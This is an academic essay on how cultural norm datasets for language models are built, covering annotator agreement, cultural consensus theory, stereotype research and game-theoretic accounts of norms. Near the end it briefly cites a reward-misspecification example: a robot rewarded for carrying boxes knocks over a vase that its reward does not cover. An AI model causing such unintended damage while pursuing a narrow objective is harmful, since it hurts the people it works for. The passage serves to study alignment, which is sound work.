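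NormBank's workers had to pass a qualification test and submit three good trial annotations, on which the researchers wrote individual feedback, before they could start the main task. When other people rated a sample of the results, they found 82.5% of the situations sensible, meaning that all the stated conditions could hold at once, but a majority of raters judged only 55% fully correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute this to differences in what annotators know and believe. One annotator, who was probably familiar with the tradition, marked honouring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal, while another, who did not know the tradition, marked it as unexpected. This disagreement was between someone in America who had heard of a custom and someone who had not, rather than among Cambodians about their own customs.

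CulturalBench comes closest to the ideal of using informed members as witnesses. People wrote down customs from their own experience, for example that Singaporeans reserve seats with packets of tissues, and a language model turned each one into a question with four options. Five people from the region then answered each question. They could tick several options, or say that none was correct or that they did not know. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the five ticked the same option, which cut the collection from over 3,000 questions to 1,696.

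For some questions that failed the test, the lack of agreement was a sign that the researchers had asked the wrong population. People elsewhere in Britain knew nothing about some Welsh customs, so the researchers sent the questions about those customs to people living in Wales. They could do the same for particular groups in the USA, but for most countries the recruitment platform offered no finer categories. In those countries, the test removed questions about regional customs as well as any on which people really differ.

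According to Chiu and colleagues, BLEnD's annotators supplied their own answers instead of choosing among options, and the builders combined these answers into questions without having people check the final versions. An answer that several people volunteer is better evidence than one they tick, because the wording has not suggested it to them. But the 500 questions cover food, sport, family, education, working life and holidays, and much of what people know about these topics is not normative. For example, playing a country's most popular sport may be a custom in Bicchieri's sense, with no expectation that anyone ought to play it.

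### Estimating competence without an answer key

How much are five matching answers worth? Researchers in anthropology faced a similar problem long before language models. A fieldworker in an unfamiliar society wants to know, say, which illnesses people there regard as contagious. She doesn't know the answers, so she cannot grade her informants, and she cannot tell the good ones from the bad ones. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both the answers and each informant's competence from the pattern of agreement alone. Their method, cultural consensus theory, makes three assumptions:

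- There is a single answer key, so each question has one answer that is correct for everyone in the group.
- Informants answer independently. Once the correct answer is fixed, one person's mistakes do not make another person's more likely.
- Each informant is equally competent on all the questions.

An informant's competence, *D*, is the probability that she knows the answer. If she does not know it, she guesses among the *L* options without favouring any of them. Hence

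probability of a correct answer = *D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*

With *D* = 0.7 and two options, this is 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, so the informant is right 85% of the time. Now suppose that five such informants answer independently and the fieldworker goes with the majority. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- all five are right: 0.85⁵ = 0.444
- exactly four are right: 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 = 0.392
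- exactly three are right: 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² = 0.138

The total is about 0.973, so five fairly good informants together are as reliable as one informant with a competence of about 0.95. If the fieldworker accepts an answer only when at least four of the five agree, she will drop about 16% of her questions but be right on 99.7% of the rest. These calculations assume that each question has two options and one answer, so they don't carry over exactly to CulturalBench, but they explain why a threshold of four out of five is attractive.

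The clever part of the theory is that it recovers *D* without an answer key. Two informants, *i* and *j*, give the same answer either because both know it or by luck:

probability that *i* and *j* agree = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*

When each question has two options, doubling the share of questions on which two members agree and subtracting 1 gives the product of their competences, *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ. If Amal and Badr agree on 81.5% of a long list of yes-or-no questions, Amal and Dina on 72.5%, and Badr and Dina on 67.5%, the products are 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35. Multiplying the two products that involve Amal and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Dividing each of her two products by 0.9 gives 0.7 for Badr and 0.5 for Dina, without anyone needing to know the correct answers.

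When members' competences are known, their votes should be weighted accordingly. Amal is right 95% of the time, so the odds that her answer is correct are 19 to 1. The odds are 17 to 3 for Badr and 3 to 1 for Dina. If Badr and Dina both answer "yes" and Amal answers "no", the combined odds for "yes" are 17/3 × 3 = 17 to 1, against 19 to 1 for "no". The best guess is narrowly "no", although a simple majority vote would give "yes". Similarly, on a question about the Cambodian New Year, an annotator who knows the tradition should outweigh several who have never heard of it, but a majority vote among workers in America would let those several prevail.

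The theory assumes that informants share one answer key, and it includes a test of that assumption. If they do share a key, the corrected agreement between any two people is the product of their competences, so one underlying factor explains the whole table of agreements. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which produces numbers called eigenvalues that measure how much of the agreement each factor accounts for. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest eigenvalue should be at least three times the next one, and few or no informants should have a negative competence. If the data fail this test, the group may have no shared answer key, or it may contain subgroups with different ones.

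In an idealised case, twenty informants each have a competence of 0.7. If they all share one answer key, the largest eigenvalue is 20 × 0.49 = 9.8 and the next is close to zero. If ten are old and ten are young, and the answers of the old are unrelated to those of the young, there are two eigenvalues of 4.9, and the data correctly fail the test. But if eighteen belong to a majority and two to a minority with its own customs, the eigenvalues are about 8.8 and 1.0, and the data pass easily. The two members of the minority get a competence near zero, so an analyst who relied on the test would wrongly conclude that they know little about their own culture, which differs from the majority's. In this set-up, the test can miss a minority of up to a quarter of the informants. CulturalBench's rule can miss minorities in a similar way, since it keeps a question even if the fifth person disagrees because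 she belongs to another religion or region.

### When informants make the same mistake

The 97% figure depends on informants making errors independently. Suppose that Egyptian hosts do not in fact mind an empty plate, but everyone in Egypt has heard that they do, and each informant repeats the story 85% of the time. By the same calculation, a majority of five now gives the wrong answer 97% of the time, and adding more informants makes the wrong answer almost certain. If one question in ten is of this kind, a majority of five is right on about 88% of all the questions, and adding informants cannot raise this above 90%.

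The test for a single answer key cannot distinguish shared knowledge from a shared stereotype, because both make people agree with one another. If most informants share a stereotype, one who knows better will agree with the others less often and get a lower competence score. The result is a stereotype assigned high confidence. How often this happens is an empirical question, and supporters of the stereotype view cite studies in which groups misdescribe themselves. Errors could become shared because people in one country often learn from the same schoolbooks, films and tourist slogans. The annotators may also be more alike than people in their country generally are. Chiu and colleagues report that their recruitment platform had fewer than 30 active annotators from Bangladesh, who had to answer questions in English.

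Consensus theorists can reply that they use "correct" to mean culturally correct. If the question is which illnesses people regard as contagious, the answer is the belief people share, even if doctors disagree with it. How much this helps someone building a norm dataset depends on which question the annotators answered.

The answer to "What do people here usually do?" doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so a whole country can get it wrong. CulturalBench's question about what Singaporeans use to reserve seats is of this type. Each honest answer to "Would you mind?" is itself a small part of the injunctive norm, so a large enough sample of honest answers establishes what most people approve of. "Would most people here mind?" falls between these two. Like the landlords in Oregon, people can be wrong about one another's opinions and still be right about the norm. So agreement on this question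 is decent evidence of a normative expectation even when it is poor evidence of opinion. But it doesn't show whether people would change their conduct if their expectations changed, which Bicchieri's definition requires.

Another difficulty is that even honest, well-informed informants can disagree. Cultural consensus theory treats a disagreement as somebody's mistake, but a norm can exist in a group where a third of the members reject it. If 70% of people in a region would pick a certain answer, five people chosen at random will reach CulturalBench's threshold for that answer about 53% of the time. The chance is 34% if 60% would pick it, and 92% if 90% would. Whether a contested custom enters the benchmark therefore depends largely on chance, and if it does enter, its gold label looks the same as that of a custom nearly everyone recognises.

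### Keeping the disagreement

The builders can reply that nobody has to reduce the answers to one label. They can publish how many people gave each answer, and CultureBank's agreement score is an attempt to do this for comments on social media. Ziems and colleagues took a step in this direction by surveying their annotators' political leanings and moral views and releasing the results with NormBank, so that users can look for patterns in the disagreements. The public version of Social Chemistry 101 doesn't show who gave which answer, so Galarnyk and colleagues had to ask its creators for that information.

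This is the right response to real variation, but it requires many more respondents. If four people out of five give the same answer, the share of the population who would give it could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. To estimate that share to within about ten percentage points, a builder needs roughly 100 people per question. CulturalBench's 1,696 questions would then need about 170,000 answers instead of about 8,500, and the platform could not have supplied 100 people from Bangladesh. Forbes and colleagues asked 50 people about each rule, but only for 400 of their 292,000 rules.

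A distribution of answers also doesn't reveal a shared stereotype. If 95 people in 100 repeat the story about the empty plate, the published share will be 95%, which will look like a very secure norm. Comparing people's own views with their predictions of what others will say can do better. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004), which Galarnyk and colleagues cite as a forerunner of this kind of annotation, uses those predictions to encourage honest answers about people's own views. Dataset builders could use the same two questions to look for mistaken beliefs about the group. Suppose that 80 people in 100 say they do not mind Ana's coins, but on average they predict that only 40 would say so. The gap shows that people in X misjudge one another. Either question alone would have produced an ordinary-looking entry, with tipping acceptable in one case and unacceptable in the other. Social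 Chemistry 101 has the prediction for every rule but lacks the same workers' own verdicts, so it can't be used for this comparison.

The builders' last suggestion is to let users state their own norms. GPT-4 matched most of the labels in NormAd-ETI once it had the rule of thumb, which is some evidence that this would work, since it shows that a model can apply a rule it is given. A user who writes "in my family we finish everything on the plate" gives the model more information about the dinner she is planning than any national average could. Ziems and colleagues make a related proposal about the data, that people affected by a norm should control how it is audited.

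This works for people who know the norms they live by. A visitor who asks how to behave at dinner in Cairo does not know the rule, so she cannot state it. She has to rely on what other people have said about Egypt, and the most useful answer would include how many of them said it, who they were, and whether they were describing their own reaction or guessing at someone else's.

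## The case that the datasets record stereotypes

A visitor who relies on what other people say about Egypt gets a selection of Egyptian customs. Critics of norm datasets argue that this selection leans in a predictable direction, and that the format of the datasets makes the problem worse. Their case comes down to three steps:

1. People who describe a country to outsiders pick out what is different about it.
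2. A country label then spreads the selected trait over everyone who lives there.
3. A gold label turns what some people tend to do into a rule with one correct answer.

This can happen even if nobody lies or dislikes Egyptians. An annotator can start the process by honestly answering a question about what is typical of her country.

### Why a minority custom can seem typical

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, give an exact account of how "typical" can mislead. They are economists, but they take their main idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who held that a trait seems representative of a group when it is much more common there than in some comparison group. The measure is a ratio:

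representativeness of a trait = (share of the group with the trait) ÷ (share of the comparison group with the trait)

Florida is their main example. Only about 17% of Floridians are over 65, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44, as in the rest of the United States. But Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of people over 65, so people think of Floridians as elderly. Similarly, people think of the Irish as red-haired, although only about 10% of them are.

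Suppose 20% of people in country X leave some food on the plate, compared with 5% elsewhere. The custom is four times as common in X, so it looks characteristic of X, though 80% of people there do not follow it. Now suppose 95% of people thank their host, in X and everywhere else. Thanking the host is no more common in X than elsewhere, so nobody would mention it in an account of what is special about X, even though almost everyone there does it.

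The model also predicts how far people's estimates will be off. Bordalo and colleagues assume that people have the true shares somewhere in memory, but that representative traits come to mind more easily and get too much weight. In one version of the model,

believed share of a trait = (true share × ratioᶿ) ÷ (the sum of true share × ratioᶿ over all the alternatives)

where θ measures how strongly representativeness distorts recall. If θ is 0, beliefs are accurate. If θ is 1, the calculation for the plate custom is:

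- people who leave food: 0.20 × 4 = 0.80
- people who do not: 0.80 × (0.80/0.95) = 0.67
- believed share who leave food: 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.54

A custom that one person in five follows now seems to be followed by a majority. With θ at 2, the believed share is 85%. An annotator whose memory worked like this would sincerely confirm that most people in X leave food on the plate. Other annotators with the same comparison in mind would make the same error, which would violate cultural consensus theory's assumption that annotators' errors are independent.

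The believed share depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose X has a neighbour where 40% of people leave food. Compared with that neighbour, the ratio for X is 0.5, and with θ at 1 the believed share falls to about 9%. So a profile of X for readers from a country where few people leave food might list the custom, while a profile for the neighbours might describe people in X as clearing their plates, even though behaviour in X is the same in both cases. It therefore matters that the Cultural Atlas explains other countries to Australians, and that many of its informants live in Australia.

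Bordalo and colleagues tested the model in the laboratory by showing participants a group of everyday objects next to a comparison group. When they changed only the comparison group, participants' assessments of the original group shifted towards the types that had become representative. They also analysed surveys of what Americans think Democrats and Republicans believe. Respondents exaggerated the real differences between the parties, and how much they exaggerated depended on how representative the positions were. Neither test involved customs, so the 54% illustrates a mechanism and is not an estimate of the error in any dataset.

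In the model, a stereotype can also be right about most of a group. When two groups differ in what most of their members do, the representative trait is also the common one, as with blond Swedes. If 90% of people in X take off their shoes indoors and 10% do elsewhere, the model predicts that people will believe the share in X is over 99%. An entry about shoes would then be right about the majority and leave out only the remaining tenth. But "people in X take off their shoes" and "people in X leave food on the plate" have the same form, so a reader can't tell from the sentences alone which one describes a majority.

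Some datasets select for distinctive norms by design, regardless of what anyone remembers. CANDLE's ranking formula gives distinctive statements higher scores, and the instructions used to create NormAd-ETI called for rules that people in other cultures would find inappropriate.

### From a tendency to a rule

Linguists call sentences like "People in X leave food on the plate" generics. They express a generalisation that allows exceptions, without specifying how many. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object that BLEnD's questions invite generic answers. The questions include what young people from Spain usually drink at a night club and how people in Greece celebrate New Year's Day. Different people notice different generalisations about the same subject, so there may be no answer they would all agree on. Branco and colleagues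 think that such questions easily lead to stereotypes, and that some of the answers are what an outsider would find picturesque.

They trace part of the problem to how the builders reused questions. An annotator from one country wrote a question, and the builders then translated it and swapped in another country's name. One result is a question about the main dish people in China eat at Thanksgiving, which China does not celebrate. Asking nearly the same questions about every country imposes an outsider's list of topics on each.

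This criticism is fair, but the remedy is itself biased towards differences. Branco and colleagues define a group's culture as what the group itself regards as its own, which helps to set it apart from others. A dataset that followed this definition would be an improvement because insiders would choose the customs, but it would still favour customs that are much more common inside the group than outside it over customs that nearly everyone follows.

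Gold labels then remove any vagueness in the generic sentence. If a benchmark includes the plate custom from X as a rule, a story about a guest who clears his plate gets the label "not acceptable", although four guests in five do the same. The share of guests who follow the custom is 20% in life, perhaps 54% in someone's memory, and 100% in the benchmark. This is close to a worst case, because people may approve of a custom they don't follow, so the injunctive norm could be stronger than the behaviour suggests. But a builder who has asked only what is typical cannot know whether this is true.

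*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 hand-picked cultural benchmarks for six faults. It also sorted them by whether they treat culture as knowledge to recall, as preferences, as something people enact in particular situations, or as a source of bias. Most of the prominent benchmarks fall under knowledge or preferences. Almost all 20 draw on sources that over-represent Western, urban and online populations, and 16 let a few annotators stand for a whole culture. Seven reduce moral judgement to survey scales or yes-or-no answers, six treat countries as cultures, six assume a consensus, and four leave out the context that people would need to judge a situation.

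These counts are only a rough guide. The list of results has 21 rows instead of 20, and NormAd is not marked as treating countries as cultures, although it sorts every story by country. AlKhamissi and colleagues also write that NormAd takes majority votes as the correct answers, but its labels come from instructions to GPT-4-turbo. They say they aim for conceptual clarity rather than statistical coverage, and the paper is best read that way. Its most useful point for this argument is that disagreement is a normal part of a culture, so a dataset builder who discards it as noise misdescribes the culture rather than just simplifying it.

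### Collections of stereotypes that look much the same

Some researchers collect stereotypes on purpose, to test whether a model repeats them. AlKhamissi and colleagues put these stereotype benchmarks in a separate category from benchmarks of cultural knowledge, but the two can be hard to tell apart in form.

SeeGULL (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) is a large collection of stereotypes. Each entry pairs the name of a group, usually a nationality, with an attribute. Language models proposed the pairs, and people from different parts of the world then judged whether each one was a stereotype that exists in society. A norm dataset can be built in almost the same way, with a model drafting entries about a country and annotators confirming them. The main difference is that SeeGULL's annotators report that people say something about a group, while a norm dataset's annotators report that it is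 true or ought to be.

*StereoKG* (Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues, 2022) mined Reddit and Twitter for statements about five nationalities and five religious groups. It describes the result as a collection of both cultural knowledge and stereotypes, and does not try to separate the two. CultureBank's builders used a similar method but call their product cultural knowledge.

Many SeeGULL entries describe people rather than situations, because they attach an adjective or a type of person to a nationality. Norms and stereotypes overlap most in entries that describe a general habit, such as "Japanese people do not tip". That sentence alone does not determine whether a researcher should classify it as a stereotype, which a model should avoid applying to individuals, or as a norm, which a model should produce on request.

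### When people describe their own nation

Dataset builders who ask insiders can reply that people know what their own compatriots are like, though outsiders may go by what is striking. The best-known test of that assumption concerns personality. Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, asked 3,989 people, mostly college students, to rate the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as one from anxious and worrying to calm and relaxed.

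The researchers compared these descriptions with two sets of measurements of real people on the same 30 traits. In one set, 11,479 people in 47 cultures had rated someone they knew well, and in the other, 25,732 people in 30 cultures had rated themselves. If the students' beliefs about their compatriots were accurate, measured anxiety should have been high in the cultures where students described them as anxious.

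People's beliefs about the typical member of their culture did not match measured personality. The median of 70 correlations between believed and measured traits was 0.04. The researchers also compared the whole profile of the typical member with the average measured profile within each culture. When the measurements came from acquaintances, agreement ranged from −0.57 in England to 0.40 in Poland, with a median of zero. Only Poland showed significant agreement with both sets of measurements. Beliefs also differed far more between cultures than measured personality did. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, German-speaking Swiss rated their typical compatriot 28 points more conscientious than Indonesians rated theirs. In acquaintances' ratings, the largest gap in conscientiousness between any two cultures was 8 points.

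What makes the study important for norm datasets is how consistent the beliefs were. Any two raters from the same culture agreed only weakly, with a median reliability of 0.17, but there were on average 81 raters per culture. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *n* raters is

reliability of the average = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With *n* = 81 and *r* = 0.17, this gives 0.94, the median that Terracciano and colleagues report for the 30 traits. A second group of 81 students would have described their country in nearly the same way. Pooling many insiders' answers therefore measured a shared belief very reliably, but the belief had almost no relation to the trait it was about. A dataset builder who took high agreement as a sign of accuracy would have rated these entries among the best in the dataset.

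Later work on particular countries supports the same conclusion. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* reviews research in which Canadians' and Americans' descriptions of themselves were virtually opposites. When participants instead rated a fellow Canadian or American they knew well, the two average profiles did not differ. Both Italians and foreigners believe that southern Italians are warm and northern Italians cold and organised, but direct ratings of personality do not differ between the two groups.

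### The dispute over the measurements

Critics of Terracciano's study replied that the personality scores may be wrong, rather than the stereotypes. Their main reason is the reference-group effect, which Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) described in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* People who rate themselves on a scale, say from 1 ("not at all punctual") to 5 ("very punctual"), compare themselves with the people around them. Someone who is always exactly on time may give herself a 2 if all her friends are early.

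In an extreme case, this makes comparisons between countries useless. Suppose everyone's rating is 3 plus the difference between their own punctuality and their country's average. These differences average to zero within each country, so every country's mean rating is 3, however much the countries differ in punctuality. Heine and colleagues found signs of a similar effect with collectivism. Experts on both regions agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires did not show the expected difference. The difference grew when the researchers changed which group participants compared themselves with.

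Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008) applied this objection to national character in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* They used indicators of conscientiousness that do not depend on anyone's rating, such as the accuracy of a country's public clocks. These indicators correlated strongly with beliefs about national character, but not with people's ratings of themselves or their acquaintances. For this one trait, then, the stereotype may have been a better guide than the personality test. Language may be another source of truth in stereotypes. According to *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, a study of Canadian and American tweets, beliefs about the two nations resemble the way their people write.

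Terracciano and colleagues also had some evidence that the personality scores are valid. Average scores are similar in countries with close historical ties, such as Germany and Austria, which would be surprising if the scores were meaningless. The tests also confirm common beliefs about men and women, such as the belief that women are warmer. This second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because men and women in the same country compare themselves with many of the same people. The 2005 study shows that people in a country can agree about their national character even when their beliefs don't match the country's average test scores. It is less certain whether the beliefs or the scores are wrong.

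The reference-group effect can also distort norm datasets. Social Chemistry 101 asks annotators how much cultural pressure people feel to follow a rule. An annotator in a strict community may describe as moderate the same pressure that someone in a relaxed community would call intense. If dataset builders asked this question in several countries, they could not safely compare the answers. Answers to a question about a particular reaction, such as whether a host would comment on an empty plate, depend less on each annotator's own standards.

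### Why personality is only an analogy for norms

Even if the self-stereotypes in the 2005 study are entirely false, people may still be good judges of their own norms. One reason is that customs can differ between countries much more than personality does. Nearly everyone in one country may remove their shoes at the door, and hardly anyone in another. Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, compared 130,602 people in 22 countries on 30 traits and found support for their hypothesis that differences between countries are small. When two countries hardly differ in personality, almost any belief about how they differ will be an exaggeration.

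People also get better feedback about norms than about national character. A guest who wears her shoes into the living room may see her host wince and know better next time, but a student who believes that Canadians are agreeable can go his whole life without being corrected. The feedback about norms is still far from perfect. As the landlords in Oregon show, people can't correct each other if they all keep their opinions to themselves.

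Norms differ from personality traits mainly in that shared beliefs about what others expect help keep a norm in place, even when those beliefs are wrong about people's opinions. A shared belief that people in X are conscientious does not make them so. The analogy with personality is therefore strongest for entries about what people are like or usually do, and weakest for entries about what they expect of each other. Many norm datasets mix these kinds of entry, so the personality research is a reason to separate them rather than to reject them all.

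### Talk about a culture

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) makes the more radical claim that researchers who mine what people write online about cultures can learn *only* stereotypes.

The argument starts from sociolinguistics, the study of how language use relates to social life. Many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop" where others would say "soda". The word is a sign that the speaker may be a Midwesterner, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. Once people notice it, they start to say that Midwesterners say "pop", and that saying itself becomes part of American culture. Researchers who collect sentences about Midwesterners collect the saying, so they learn how the writers see the Midwest and only incidentally what the Midwest is like.

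Norms and stereotypes can also diverge over time. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and hospitable, an image that grew out of the city's immigrant and industrial working class. Many residents now work in hospitals and universities. A dataset of statements about Pittsburgh would record the image long after the conditions behind it had changed. It would also miss every custom that nobody thinks to mention, and Zhou and colleagues point out that more text of the same kind would not fix this.

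Their conclusion depends partly on what "stereotype" means. They use the linguist William Labov's definition, in which stereotypes are the linguistic forms that people talk about. By that standard, anything researchers find in talk about a culture is a stereotype almost by definition. A sentence about removing shoes would count even if it were true of everyone, gave exact percentages and was never used to judge an individual. Their argument about where the data come from is convincing, but it doesn't show that the entries are stereotypes in the ordinary sense of ignoring variation between people.

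It also applies unevenly to norms, since people often sustain a norm by talking about it. "In Egypt, guests leave some food" is a remark about Egyptians, perhaps from a traveller. A mother might help sustain the same norm by whispering to her son at dinner, "Leave some, what will they think of us?" Zhou and colleagues recommend studying exchanges in which people enforce or dispute a norm, but most existing datasets consist of remarks like the one about Egyptians.

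Zhou and colleagues do not dismiss the existing datasets, because a saying about a group usually has some connection to the pattern behind it. Many dataset builders share their worries. Of 57 papers on culture and language models, 28% listed as a limitation that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within groups, and 14% listed that they might have collected stereotypes.

### Rules that are both accurate and stereotypical

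Most annotation schemes cannot measure how common this problem is, because annotators judge only whether a statement is true. For *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark each norm for a country as correct, incorrect or unsure, and removed norms that at least two marked incorrect. Agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.86. A stereotype that annotators believed, or one that was true, would have stayed in the dataset.

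Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, asked about stereotypes separately. They took the plots of 20 films each from China, India, Iran and the United States from English Wikipedia. People who had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the past fifteen years read a plot and wrote rules of thumb it brought to mind that people in their culture would accept. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote rules for the same plots. A different group of 56 people then rated the rules about their own culture. They scored each rule from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for how specific it was to the culture, and said whether it reinforced a stereotype.

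The more specific a rule was to one country, the more likely raters were to call it a stereotype, with a correlation of 0.46. The argument about selection predicts this pattern, and it means that a builder who prefers distinctive rules will tend to collect more stereotypes as well. However, the correlation is moderate, and specificity accounts for about 21% of the variation in the stereotype ratings. Raters also answered the questions about specificity and stereotypes one after the other, which may have made their answers more alike.

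People wrote more stereotypical rules than GPT-4o did, so having insiders write the rules does not prevent stereotypes. Liu and colleagues suggest that people are less careful when they describe their own group, because others tolerate stereotypical remarks from its members. They also suggest that GPT-4o may have learned fewer specific customs, and that its training makes it less likely to write anything offensive. Its rules were about as accurate overall as the human ones, but more generic.

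The clearest result comes from individual rules. All five raters gave "It is important to study hard in school" the top score for accuracy in China and also called it a stereotype. The same happened with "It is traditional to get an arranged marriage" for India. The raters evidently thought a rule could be both accurate and a stereotype.

However, raters judged most of the rules not to be stereotypes, which counts against a sweeping version of the stereotype view. Film plots lead people to write general rules, such as one against killing a child, so a collection of etiquette might contain a larger share of stereotypes. Some of the ratings are also puzzling. All three people who answered the question called "It is inappropriate to shut down a college" a stereotype about China, though it's hard to see which stereotype they meant. The raters all lived in the United States or Canada, and the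 ten from Iran may have been more alert to what North Americans say about their country than people in Tehran would be.

Defenders of the datasets can base their main reply on the film study. If a rule can be both accurate and a stereotype, then calling an entry a stereotype doesn't show that it is wrong. The fault may lie in how someone applies the entry, as with the waiter who judges a customer by his passport.

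This reply works for customs that most people follow, but not for the plate custom in the worked example, which would mislead even a careful visitor because 80% of people in X do not follow it. The reply also gives builders too little responsibility for how models apply their datasets, since a dataset's format influences this. A gold label rewards the model for giving one answer for a whole country, much as a person who stereotypes applies one description to every individual in a group.

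Liu and colleagues observed this kind of application in GPT-4o. They asked it to estimate how people from each country would rate the accuracy of certain rules, and collected 30 answers per rule. For "It is not encouraged to live alone as a young bachelor", it mostly predicted the highest rating from Iranians, while the Iranian raters' answers varied considerably. For "It is bad to work all of the time", it mostly predicted that Chinese people would disagree, although the Chinese raters agreed moderately. Nobody had trained GPT-4o on these ratings, so the example is not evidence about the effect of any particular dataset. But a norm dataset with one label per country would not have corrected either prediction, and the first might have matched its label.

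## The case for defining norms by what they do for cooperation

Both views so far treat a norm as something a particular group has, and they differ over how far to trust what the group's members say about it. A functional definition starts instead from the problem a rule solves. "People in X queue for the bus" becomes "when several people want something only one can have at a time, they take it in order of arrival and object when someone pushes in". The new sentence mentions no country, so it can't be a stereotype about one, and nobody from X has to confirm it.

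That would suit a dataset builder well, but the philosophers and economists who developed the idea mostly wanted to explain why norms exist. Many of their explanations use game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what others do.

### Norms as solutions to games

Ullmann-Margalit, in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), argued that certain types of norm are possible solutions to problems that certain types of situation pose. She distinguished three types of situation:

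- In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, but each person gains by leaving the effort to others.
- In a coordination situation, people want to do whatever the others do.
- In a situation of inequality, or partiality, one side is better off than the other, and a norm protects its position.

In a review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's *The Emergence of Norms*, Piper (1988) gives norms of honour, driving and private property as examples of the three classes.

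A norm can solve a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two neighbours share a drain, and each decides whether to help clear it. The table gives one neighbour's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| | The neighbour helps | The neighbour shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 3 | 0 |
| Shirk | 5 | 1 |

If the neighbour helps, a person gets 5 by shirking and 3 by helping, and if the neighbour shirks, 1 by shirking and 0 by helping. Shirking is better in both cases, so both shirk and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by helping.

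Now suppose that anyone who shirks suffers a sanction that lowers their payoff by *s*. If the neighbour helps, helping is the better choice when 3 > 5 − *s*, so *s* must be above 2. If the neighbour shirks, helping is better when 0 > 1 − *s*, so *s* must be above 1. A sanction above 2 therefore makes helping the best choice whatever the neighbour does. A sanction of 1.5 is too weak, because shirking is still better when the neighbour helps. If people notice only half of all shirking, the sanction must be above 4 to have the same effect. Norms of reciprocity or promise-keeping "transform" such games in this sense, as Bicchieri puts it in *The Rules We Live By*.

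The rule "help with the drain or face a sanction above 2" solves the problem for any two people with these payoffs, wherever they live. But the calculation doesn't explain who imposes the sanction. Scolding a neighbour is unpleasant, and each resident would rather leave it to someone else, so enforcement can be a prisoner's dilemma too.

The choice of driving side is a coordination problem. Suppose a driver scores 1 when she meets someone who keeps to the same side and 0 otherwise. If a share *q* of the other drivers keep left, keeping left scores *q* on average and keeping right scores 1 − *q*, so left is better when *q* is above one half and right is better when it is below. Once nearly everyone keeps to one side, each driver has a good reason to do the same, even without police. The rule's function requires drivers to share a side but doesn't determine which, so a visitor who knew what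 the rule was for would still have to find out which side the locals drive on.

Much etiquette seems to work like this. The description "guests show that the host has provided enough" fits both the Egyptian and the Cypriot rule in the Cultural Atlas, so it doesn't settle whether Michael should have finished his food.

Different norms can also serve the same function when people's interests partly conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an analysis by the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, in which two people want to spend time together but prefer different activities. Threats and promises are tiring, so agreeing on a rule, such as taking turns, is easier. A rule that the older person always chooses would save them the same arguments.

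A supporter of functional definitions can accept all this and still argue that knowing a norm's function helps a collector decide what to ask. "How does a guest here show that she has had enough?" invites a more specific answer than "What are good table manners in Egypt?" and doesn't reward the annotator for finding something unusual. The answers can also be compared across countries, although somebody in Egypt still has to provide the Egyptian one.

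Mackie (2018), in *Social Norms of Coordination and Cooperation*, gives another reason to classify norms by the problem they solve. He gave up the sharp distinction between social norms and conventions after it led to too much confusion when he tried to apply it to actual practices and teach it to practitioners. He recommends a version of Ullmann-Margalit's scheme, in which norms of cooperation and norms of coordination are both social norms.

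Norms of partiality fit the functional view less well. A norm that protects property solves a problem for owners but may do little for people who own nothing. In *Where Do Norms Come From?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) finds Ullmann-Margalit's treatment of the other two classes convincing but thinks this one needs much more work. He stresses that people adapt their preferences to what they can get and sometimes hide what they really want. A woman who tells an annotator that women in her village like to eat after the men may have grown used to it, or she may be careful about what she says to strangers. Self-description is least reliable for these norms, so asking who benefits adds the most here. However, the answer may be that the norm serves one group at another's expense rather than helping them cooperate.

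### Inferring norms from enforcement and conduct

AI researchers have taken up the functional approach because nobody can write down every rule a machine should follow. It would help if the machine could work out the rules for itself.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares writing a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions, to writing a contract. Economists and lawyers have studied incomplete contracts for decades. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance, but people can't write one because they can't foresee every circumstance, describe it clearly or prove afterwards what happened. In the same way, the designer of an AI system can't write a reward function that covers everything people care about.

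Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function doesn't cover vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't cover vases either would walk around it, because she expects to lose money, reputation or peace of mind if she breaks it. Courts and customs supply the missing terms of her contract. In this account, norms help people cooperate by allowing them to make agreements with gaps, because both sides can predict how others will fill them.

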